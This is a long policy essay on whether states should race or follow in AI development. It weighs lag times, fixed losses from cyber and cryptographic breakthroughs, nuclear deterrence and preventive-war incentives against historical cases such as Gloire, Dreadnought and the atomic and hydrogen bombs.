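A window of vulnerability opens on the day a rival can use a capability, which may be long after it trains a model that has it. An attacker whose model is good at hacking still has to choose targets, find a way into particular networks and build tools. The window closes when the state can match the capability or defend against it, whichever comes first. Three times determine its length, all counted in months from the day the rival's model first has the ability:

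- **T** is the time the rival needs to put the capability to use.
- **M** is the time the state needs to match it, as before.
- **D** is the time the state needs to build a defence.

The window lasts the smaller of M and D, minus T. If T is 1, M is 5 and D is 4, the state is exposed for three months. If the rival instead needs six months to prepare, there is no window, because the defence is ready first. The decision rule counted the state as exposed for all M months, so it overstated the harm from a rival that is slow to turn models into weapons.

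Matching a rival's capability does not always remove the danger. Two states that can black out each other's cities may both hold back for fear of reprisal. But being able to read a rival's messages does not stop the rival from reading one's own, so a state remains exposed to espionage until it has a defence.

### The nuclear window that nobody used

The phrase comes from the American nuclear debate of the late 1970s. Critics of the arms talks with Moscow, including the former official Paul Nitze, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough accurate warheads to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. The president would then have to give in or order a less accurate submarine strike, mainly on cities, and the Soviets would strike American cities in return. The window would close once the United States had land-based missiles that could survive an attack. Ronald Reagan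 repeated the warning in his 1980 campaign.

A state can be vulnerable in one area without being vulnerable overall. The American silos were probably becoming easier to destroy, but they held only part of the country's arsenal. In 1983 a commission Reagan had appointed advised against judging the land-based missiles in isolation, because an attacker would also have to deal with submarines and bombers.

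The Soviet Union never attacked. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that a passing military advantage is enough to start a war. Germany had a better chance against France and Russia in 1905, just after Japan had beaten Russia, than it had in 1914, but it did not attack in 1905. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 either. The expected harm from a rival's temporary advantage is therefore the harm the rival could do multiplied by the chance that it would do it.

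### Losses that happen at once

Some harms grow for as long as a state is behind. Others happen mostly at the start, and catching up does not reverse them.

| Harm | How it builds up | After the state catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and foreign users | Month by month | The state can win some back |
| Intelligence about its plans and forces | Month by month | The flow may stop, but the rival keeps what it has learned |
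| A crippling cyberattack | In hours or days | Repairs take time, and some damage is permanent |
| Copied secrets, such as weapon designs | At once | Permanent |
| A blocked path to catching up | In days or weeks | The state may never catch up |

The last of these harms increases M itself. Suppose a state is two months behind, and its rival uses that time to wreck the state's data centres or corrupt its training data, which sets the state back another ten months. If each month behind does 10 units of harm, the total rises from 20 to 120.

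To cover harms that happen at once, the decision rule needs a fixed loss, F, which the state suffers once if its rival gets there first. The condition for racing becomes:

vL + hM + F > K

With v and h at 10, lags of two months and K at 50, a fixed loss of 30 raises the left side from 40 to 70, above K, so the state should race. Racing leaves it 30 worse off, compared with 50 for following (20 in monthly losses plus the fixed loss of 30). If the rival had only a one-in-three chance of striking, the expected fixed loss would be 10, and the two choices would be equally good.

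The table gives the left side of the rule for different lags, with v and h still at 10 and K at 50.

| Months each side needs to copy | No fixed loss | Fixed loss of 30 | Fixed loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60: race | 90: race | 120: race |
| 2 | 40: follow | 70: race | 100: race |
| 1 | 20: follow | 50: equal | 80: race |
| ½ | 10: follow | 40: follow | 70: race |

A large fixed loss can justify racing even when each side copies the other within two weeks. This is the best support for Sullivan and Feldman's second premise that can come from the rule.

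However, the fixed loss F falls to zero if the state can copy the capability, or defend against it, before the rival is ready to use it. Faster copying can therefore eliminate the loss, but does not reduce it gradually.

F should also include only the losses that going first would prevent. Suppose a state gets a new cyber weapon first and its rival copies it two months later. If the state still has no defence by then, the rival can attack, and going first has only delayed the loss. If going first prevents only a quarter of a loss of 30, F is 7.5 and the total is 47.5, so the state should follow after all.

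### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

A recent case shows how hard F can be to estimate. The encryption that protects websites, bank transfers and software updates relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A government that secretly learned to solve one quickly could read other countries' messages without their noticing.

Two sets of AI results on encryption became public within days of each other. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company said its results lowered long-term confidence in some lattices but had no practical consequences for today's security. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that outside cryptographers also saw no threat to encryption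 now in use.

The discoveries that alarmed officials are unrelated to the lattice papers and remain secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure while they were testing unreleased models. The models did not create these flaws, which lie in the mathematics behind the methods. The post-quantum standards do not share them.

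On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster. These secret discoveries are a reason to adopt the new encryption sooner, whereas the lattice papers are a mild reason for caution about it, so confusing the two could lead to the wrong response.

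Officials have not named the weakened methods, but Soghoian collects several unconfirmed guesses. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, advises people to assume the problem extends to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on the web. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way to attack widely used elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the announcements.

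It is not clear that anyone has gained an opportunity to attack. An attack that works in theory is not yet usable if it needs more computing power than any state has. However, the official wording does not rule out a narrow threat, and better AI could make an impractical attack practical.

### What a state would lose by learning late

If such an attack were practical and a rival found it first, the rival could start with messages it had already recorded. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. The rival might be able to read years of diplomatic and military traffic on the first day.

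Going first would prevent little of what looks like an enormous fixed loss. Even if the state made the discovery three months before its rival, the rival could still read everything it had recorded before the state changed its encryption. Going first would mainly give the state an earlier warning, so that it could change its encryption sooner and leave the rival fewer readable messages to record.

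The value of that warning can be measured in months. Suppose a state needs a year to change the encryption on its critical systems and starts as soon as it learns of the attack. It is exposed for nine months if it learns three months before its rival can use the attack, and for sixteen if it learns four months afterwards. The seven-month difference matters, especially in a war or a negotiation, but even the state that went first is exposed for most of a year. In practice, changing encryption can take longer. An executive order in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing theirs in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

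Forgery could do more sudden damage. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update really comes from its maker. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove some widely used software-signing methods, but it does not say that these methods are broken. If the weaknesses did extend to them, a rival could disguise malicious code as a genuine update and leave it in place for later use. Changing the encryption would not remove that code. A state that found the weakness first could stop trusting the old signatures before an attack, so this loss belongs in F.

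A state might also not know that it was behind, because a government that is reading its rival's messages will try hard to hide the fact. A follower also can't distil unpublished mathematics the way it can distil a released model. M could then be much longer than the three to seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones. But two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that other developers may find them once their models are good enough. M would then be close to the ordinary lag between models.

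The American government has responded partly by restricting the research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes accounts of the pause.

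One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A Chinese laboratory that far behind could close about two-thirds of the gap during the pause if it kept working on the same problems. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the research that American ones cannot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to make these decisions. A pause is reasonable if the main danger is that American discoveries will leak, but it makes matters worse if a rival making those discoveries first is the greater danger.

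### Is an AI lead like the Gulf War?

Some writers expect an AI lead to bring outright military dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024 by comparing a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

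Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because vast numbers of automated researchers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. But as in Kokotajlo's argument, the gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years of normal progress, far less than Iraq's disadvantage.

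Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. This argument depends on the leader's gains compounding and not leaking to its rival.

The coalition also had advantages besides technology. It had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the losses were so uneven because the coalition used advanced weapons against poorly trained troops who made serious mistakes.

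The coalition's soldiers also already had their weapons, whereas a new AI model is not yet a weapon. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes this point against Dario Amodei, who warned that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks which capability the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories and vehicles.

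To turn a model into a fleet of drones, a country has to obtain minerals, make components, build factories, train units and move equipment to the fighting. All of this adds to T. If it takes two years and the other side can copy the model in three months, the other side has most of those two years to respond. The objection is weaker for hacking, where the software is itself the weapon and T may be only days. Bauschard accepts that China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from.

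### Nuclear weapons limit what a leader can do

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He thinks better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and missile defences would stop whatever was left.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, without being able to test the operation beforehand. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37%, and a single surviving weapon could kill millions of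 people.

The defender can make the task harder with decoys, or by isolating its command systems from outside networks. Even near-perfect missile defence would not make a state safe from nuclear attack, because a desperate rival could smuggle bombs into its cities. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to its adversaries' but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

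Fearon's argument is persuasive about invasion, but it does not rule out smaller defeats. He accepts that AI could help a state take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks a state could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least in the short run, if it could disable its opponent's communications while protecting its own, though he does not know whether this is realistic. A lead of a few months could matter in such cases, because the attacker needs its advantage only for the opening of the war.

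For a nuclear-armed state that falls a few months behind, F is probably stolen secrets, damaged infrastructure or defeat in a regional war rather than the loss of the country. Those losses are large enough to justify racing for the capabilities that could cause them, mainly in cyber operations and military targeting. They do not justify unlimited sacrifices to lead in everything.

### Why a closing window can lead to an attack

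The discussion so far has assumed that the leader attacks, but a state that expects to fall behind may strike before the window opens. One reason is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Fearon's earlier paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls this the commitment problem and gives it as one explanation of why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could leave both sides better off.

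This can lead to war. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 now and another 100 later. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. If the follower attacks now, it has a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 110 to it (60% of 200, minus 10). If it waits, the leader's AI will cut that chance to 10%. War will then be worth nothing to the follower (10% of 100, minus 10), so the leader can keep all the later benefits. Even if the leader gave up the whole 100 today, the follower would get 10 more by attacking.

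Both sides would do better under a peaceful bargain than they expect to do in a war. If the follower received 60 now and 60 later, it would have 120 instead of 110, and the leader would have 80 instead of 70. But nothing would make the leader hand over the second 60 once it was strong, and because the follower can foresee this, it attacks.

The result depends on how far the balance shifts. If the follower's chance of winning fell only to 40%, a later war would be worth 30 to it, and it could demand at least that much. The leader could then keep the peace by offering 90 today. A follower that expects to catch up in three months has less to fear, so easy copying makes a preventive attack less tempting, while compounding progress makes it more tempting.

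The leader can face the same problem, because its rival cannot promise to be harmless after it catches up. If the leader knows that its advantage will last only three months, it may use that time to sabotage the rival's laboratories. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on the opposite case, where the state that is behind acts first. The report warned that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, China might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting.

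### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that this temptation could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In their view, no major power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival might either dominate the world or lose control of the AI. Other states would sabotage the project first, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

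The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A nuclear power can wait for an unmistakable attack before it retaliates, but a state following the sabotage plan has to act before the harm occurs, based on guesses about what is happening inside a rival's laboratories. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating, and the result was still very uncertain. A foreign intelligence agency could easily strike too early or too late.

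Sabotage may also achieve little. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge of how to train the next model. The saboteur might have to attack repeatedly, each time risking retaliation from a nuclear-armed state. Attacks small enough to avoid that risk might delay the leader by only a few weeks.

A follower that can copy easily has a better option than sabotage. An intruder who can get deep enough into a laboratory to ruin a training run may be able to steal the model instead, which helps the follower catch up and attracts less attention. Sabotage becomes more attractive when theft and distillation stop working. Better security at American laboratories could therefore lengthen the American lead but also give China more reason to sabotage them.

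Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage such attacks. A state can hide and harden its facilities so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer rewards for restraint, such as shared technology. Threats work best against open attacks, because the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it or may mistake it for an ordinary fault.

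Some of these remedies conflict. Hiding a data centre protects it but leaves rivals guessing about what is inside. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable because each side would know better where it stood. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

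Mueller's other point applies even if Fearon is right that AI will not defeat a nuclear deterrent. Leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its missiles might still attack. Exaggerated claims about the military value of an AI lead can therefore be dangerous. If a government tells its public that a lead of a few months will decide the future, its rival may conclude that a delay of a few months could be fatal.

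## What happened when earlier leaders raced or followed?

Governments have had to choose between racing and following before, usually over weapons. In the four cases below, the lag was much longer than the three to seven months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones.

| Innovation | First | Main rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagoing ironclad warship | France orders Gloire, March 1858 | Britain orders Warrior, May 1859 | 14 months |
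| Battleship armed only with big guns | Britain commissions Dreadnought, December 1906 | Germany commissions Nassau, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States tests, July 1945 | Soviet Union tests, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States tests, November 1952 | Soviet Union tests, November 1955 | 36 months |

In the first case the stronger naval power let a weaker rival go first. In the other three the leader raced.

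### Britain lets France build the first ironclad

From 1817 Britain aimed to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined, as Lambert explains in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*. A navy in that position has little to gain from a new kind of ship. The historian James Phinney Baxter, quoted in Breemer's *The Great Race* (2011), observed that by introducing one, such a navy "runs the risk of converting its existing fleet into junk". Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, made it official policy to avoid important changes until a foreign power forced them on Britain, and then to respond at once.

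France forced a change in March 1858 by ordering Gloire, a wooden steamship with iron plates on its sides, and two sister ships. Their likely targets were the British dockyards, above all Portsmouth, whose guns could not pierce iron. Britain had a similar design ready that month but chose not to build it, and ordered Warrior 14 months later. Warrior was nearly twice as large as Gloire and more heavily armed. Its hull was all iron, so it would not rot behind its plates as wooden hulls did. Gloire began trials in mid-1860 and Warrior entered service in the summer of 1861, which left Britain without a seagoing ironclad for about a year.

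Early in 1861 the British learned that France had ordered ten more armoured warships. The admirals warned that the French might command the Channel by the spring of 1862, but the Duke of Somerset, the politician in charge of the navy, waited several months for a better way of fixing armour. He then converted five half-built wooden battleships and ordered more large iron ships. The first conversion, Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before any of the French ships it was meant to match. By 1864 the British navy was clearly superior again. Waiting had also improved its equipment. British armour plate was at least 25% stronger than French plate, and a new British gun could pierce any French ship afloat.

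### What made following safe

Lambert argues that Britain let France go first because it knew it could build faster. Breemer's figures support this. In 1858 Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron as France. France did not finish its ironclads of 1860 until 1865 to 1867, so the British could see a threat years before it arrived. France did not hide its ships, because Napoleon III wanted them to frighten Britain into supporting his plans for Europe. British officials had detailed drawings of them.

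Following was also cheap. Britain spent about £1 million a year on new ironclads, but it would have spent at least £600,000 a year on the wooden ships they replaced.

Being behind still did Britain some harm. In 1859 naval weakness limited what it could do about the unification of Italy. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that Britain would lose its dockyards, which it needed in order to catch up, if it did not back France in a dispute over what is now Romania. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, responded by getting money for forts around the dockyards. Lambert gives the forts much of the credit for ending the danger, but he says builders had done little work on them by the time Palmerston died in 1865. In the years that mattered, the forts can have helped mainly by showing that Britain would fight.

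Britain kept following for decades. Breemer finds that it was seven years behind France in building large warships with steel, and ten years behind in mounting breech-loading guns on open turntables. Neither delay did much damage, because France could not afford enough ships to exploit its lead and cut its naval budget by a quarter after Prussia defeated it in 1870. But Britain did not choose all of these delays, since British steel was so uneven that the navy bought French steel for its first all-steel ships.

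The American advantage in computing power, seven or nine to one over China, is larger than the British advantage in iron. If the United States came second to a capability, it could run many more copies of it, much as Britain could launch more ironclads. But the United States could not count on as much warning as Britain had. An ironclad stood in a dockyard for years, whereas a laboratory can train a model in secret within months and use it the day it is finished. An AI model could also speed up the development of later ones, whereas Gloire did nothing to help its designers build the next ship. A year's lead in AI could therefore matter more than a year's lead in ironclads, which amounted to a year's output of ships.

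### Dreadnought: the same navy goes first

Britain was still following successfully in 1903. France had built armoured cruisers to attack merchant ships, and Britain had replied with more powerful ones. Britain had 22 more under construction, while France had 10 and Russia had none, according to an Admiralty memorandum that Matthew Seligmann quotes in *Jutland, History, and the First World War* (Morgan-Owen, 2017).

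Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became head of the navy in 1904, then abandoned the policy. HMS Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, while a typical battleship had four, and its turbines let it cruise at almost 21 knots. It entered service in December 1906, about 14 months after work on the hull began. According to 1914-1918-online, it made all other battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

Fisher's defenders say somebody else was about to build an all-big-gun battleship anyway. An Italian engineer had published the idea in 1903. Japan laid down Satsuma in 1905 with plans for twelve 12-inch guns, though a shortage of barrels meant most of its big guns were smaller (*The First Real Battleship*, The National Interest). The United States was working on a similar ship, South Carolina.

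The historian John Brooks disagrees. His article *Dreadnought* (2007) describes the ship as a departure from Britain's reactive policy. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, reports Brooks's further argument that Britain could safely have kept improving its older type of battleship, and that doing so would have served its interests by delaying the next round of the naval race.

Ross replies that Brooks is wrong to start from Dreadnought, because Fisher thought battleships were nearly obsolete and wanted to replace them with submarines and fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers. He says Dreadnought was a way to test the new engines and guns, and that the battlecruisers would have made the older battleships look inferior anyway. His argument depends on a revisionist reading of Fisher that Seligmann attacks in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*. Seligmann points out that Fisher's war plans relied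 on battleships to defend Britain against Germany, and that revisionists have dismissed such plans as a smokescreen because they don't fit the theory.

Whatever Fisher's motives, whether going first was wise depends partly on how soon a rival would have built a similar ship. Suppose Britain's superiority in older battleships was worth 5 units a month. If a rival would have ended it two years later, Britain lost 120 units by going first. If the rival was only six months away, it lost 30. The American South Carolina was not completed until early 1910, more than three years after Dreadnought, and one such ship would hardly have made the British fleet worthless.

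Britain's speed also supports Brooks. A navy that could build such a ship in 14 months could have waited until a rival started one and still finished first. Waiting would have meant some waste, because any battleships of the older type that Britain built in the meantime would have had short careers.

According to 1914-1918-online, critics have blamed Fisher for throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships. Both countries were starting again, so Germany could in principle draw level. But Britain outbuilt Germany and kept its lead, though it had to pay for a new fleet. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Germany might have continued the race even without Dreadnought, since it was already building a navy to challenge Britain's.

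Racing also made the follower spend time and money. Germany had to design its own ships and spend years enlarging the Kiel Canal so that they could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. An AI company that distils a rival's model avoids much of the equivalent expense, so a leader that makes its own older systems obsolete may get less in return than Britain did.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany might build one first, as refugee physicists had warned in 1939. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued anyway. Germany had had almost no chance of building one first, although nobody in Washington could have known that in 1942.

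The American monopoly on the atomic bomb began with the test of July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but Soviet leaders wanted the design that was known to work.

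The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. It could not save more because the main difficulty was getting uranium, which the country had little of at first, and building the reactors and chemical plants needed to make plutonium. Britain had the same difficulty. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb, but after the United States stopped cooperating in 1946, Britain did not test one until October 1952.

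The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but this long lead gave it little lasting control. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, his Soviet counterpart joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the talks ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1948, while the United States still had its monopoly, communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

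Part of the explanation is that the United States had very few bombs, nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. It was also hard to believe that the country would destroy cities over a limited dispute. In the decision rule's terms, L was 49 months but v was low. The monopoly may have had a value we cannot observe, if it stopped Stalin from attacking western Europe, but it is far from certain that he wanted to attack.

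An AI monopoly might be shorter than the atomic one. Someone who stole the design of a bomb still had to make the plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it, and chips are much easier to buy or rent than plutonium. But the atomic monopoly began with nine bombs, whereas an AI leader could run thousands of copies of a new model on the first day and set them to work on the next one. A four-month AI monopoly might therefore be worth more than the four-year atomic monopoly.

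### Could the Soviet Union be first with the hydrogen bomb?

The Soviet atomic bomb test of 1949 led to an argument in Washington about whether to rush the development of a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful. In October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and all eight present opposed a crash programme.

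Six of them thought that the United States should never build the weapon. In answer to the fear of being second, they argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from making its own, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States first to invite other countries to renounce it. If someone broke the pledge, they argued, American instruments would probably detect the test, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

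The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a bomb when the United States did not. They worried about the effect on allies and on Soviet confidence as well as about an attack. Both sides accepted that the Soviets might build one, but they disagreed about h and F, the harm that would follow.

On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead with developing an American one.

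The first American device, which exploded in November 1952, was about 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. It weighed more than 70 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment, so no aircraft could carry it. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some hydrogen fuel in August 1953 and a true two-stage weapon in November 1955.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the decision in *The Advisors* (1976). He concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been right about the risk. If the United States had waited until the Soviet Union showed what it could do, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb soon afterwards. In the meantime it would have had a great many atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton type more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

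Unlike Truman, York knew how the Soviet programme had turned out. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a serious objection to relying on a pledge, but a much weaker one to York's argument, because York assumes that the Soviet Union would go ahead and argues that the United States could have followed safely.

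The case for following on the hydrogen bomb rested on the atomic bomb, which already existed and could do most of the same job. A state that was behind in AI might still be able to deter an invasion with its nuclear weapons, but it has no obvious substitute for AI against a rival that can get into its networks unseen. Following was also safer with the hydrogen bomb because a test scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect as evidence. An AI training run leaves no comparable evidence, so a government waiting for proof that its rival had moved first might wait too long.

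### Why some inventions are hard to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli think copying weapons has become harder since Fisher's time. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare Germany's response to Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter. Germany caught up within a few years, mostly using skills and factories it already had. China had a modern industrial base and stolen American data, but its J-20 entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the F-22, and the early ones used Russian engines.

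They attribute this to complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. When thousands of parts affect one another, small errors in one part cause failures in others. Engineers learn to deal with this by working together for years, and much of what they know is never written in a document that a spy could steal.

This is good evidence that copying isn't always easy, but a trained model is an unusual kind of complex product. Someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn how to make it, whereas a copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (Schneider and Mittelsteadt, 2023) drew the same contrast. It argued that Chinese firms had struggled to build commercial jets even with years of state support, but could easily learn from other people's algorithms, so any lead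 in algorithms would be "fleeting at best". The lags measured since then support this reasonably well.

The Gillis' argument still applies to advanced chips and to the habits and experience a laboratory needs to produce its next model, because these are as hard to imitate as jet engines.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much armed forces must reorganise to use it. When both are high, few countries can follow and the pioneer's advantage lasts. Nuclear weapons were expensive, but air forces could deliver them without changing very much. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required a new way of fighting. Britain built the first carriers, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use them in large groups as their main striking force.

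Followers in AI can get a good model cheaply, but an armed force may then need years to adapt its training, command and equipment to it. For most military uses, obtaining the model therefore takes up only a small part of the total delay, and a country that builds the model later than its rival could still be the first to use it well. Hacking is an exception because a small team can use a new model without reorganising anything.

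Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies, putting adoption ahead of invention. Schneider and Mittelsteadt summarise two of his examples. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the United States in chemical discoveries, but American universities trained more chemical engineers, who applied European breakthroughs across many industries. A century later, the United States benefited more from computing than Japan did because it trained more hardware and software engineers and attracted others from abroad.

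These leads lasted decades, which gave the countries involved time to train a generation. Countries may not have that much time with AI, but they may not need it, because AI can do some of the engineers' work and so could ease the shortage of skilled people that slowed earlier technologies. If it does, a country that fell behind in adoption would have less time to recover than Ding's examples suggest, and access to the best models would matter more to adoption than access to the best chemistry did.

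## Can defences be ready before a capability spreads?

Britain had years to respond to a new French warship, but an AI leader may have only months before others copy its latest capability. Defensive racing therefore works only if the defences are ready in about that time.

Sullivan and Feldman advise the United States to match each advance with new layers of security and resilience. Security measures, such as guarding model weights and restricting chips, delay others from gaining a capability, while resilience limits the damage they can do once they have it.

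Delaying a capability's spread only postpones the damage unless someone uses the time to prepare. Suppose a country needs a year to adjust to a new capability, and attackers who have it would do 10 units of harm a month until the country has adjusted. If laboratory security keeps the capability from attackers for three months and the country does nothing in the meantime, it still suffers 120 units of harm, only three months later. If the country starts adjusting as soon as the capability exists, the total falls to 90.

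*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction between modifying what AI can do and adapting to it, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. It treats the two approaches as complements. But as copying gets easier, a leader gains less time by protecting its models, and the case for defensive racing depends more on resilience.

Some defences, such as a patch for a known flaw in a program, address a specific threat. Others work against attacks that nobody has foreseen. Monitoring can catch an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw, and a hospital with good backups can restore its records whatever destroyed them. Against disease, the equivalents are early detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine.

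### The deadline for defenders

To protect a piece of software, defenders have to find a weakness, write a fix and get the fix onto the machines that need it. These steps together take D months, the time to build a defence. If a country starts on the day it reaches a capability, attackers get the capability L months later and need another T months to put it to use. The defences are ready in time if:

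time to find + time to fix + time to install < L + T

If the left side is larger, the country is exposed for a period equal to the difference. In hacking, T is often only days, so defenders have little more time than the lag itself, which Barry put at six to seven months. AISI also describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

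Toner points out that each new best model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of reproducing a given level of performance drops quickly. What once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore hope to control who reaches the frontier, because that takes huge data centres. It has much less hope of permanently keeping a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, from everyone who might misuse it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

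Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. She doesn't reject these measures, but she values them because they give people time to prepare defences.

The buffer can also start before a capability exists, because defenders can begin work once researchers see clearly that it is coming. Toner thought the buffer had already started in biology by 2025, because developers' own tests showed models close to helping novices make known pathogens. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does slower copying.

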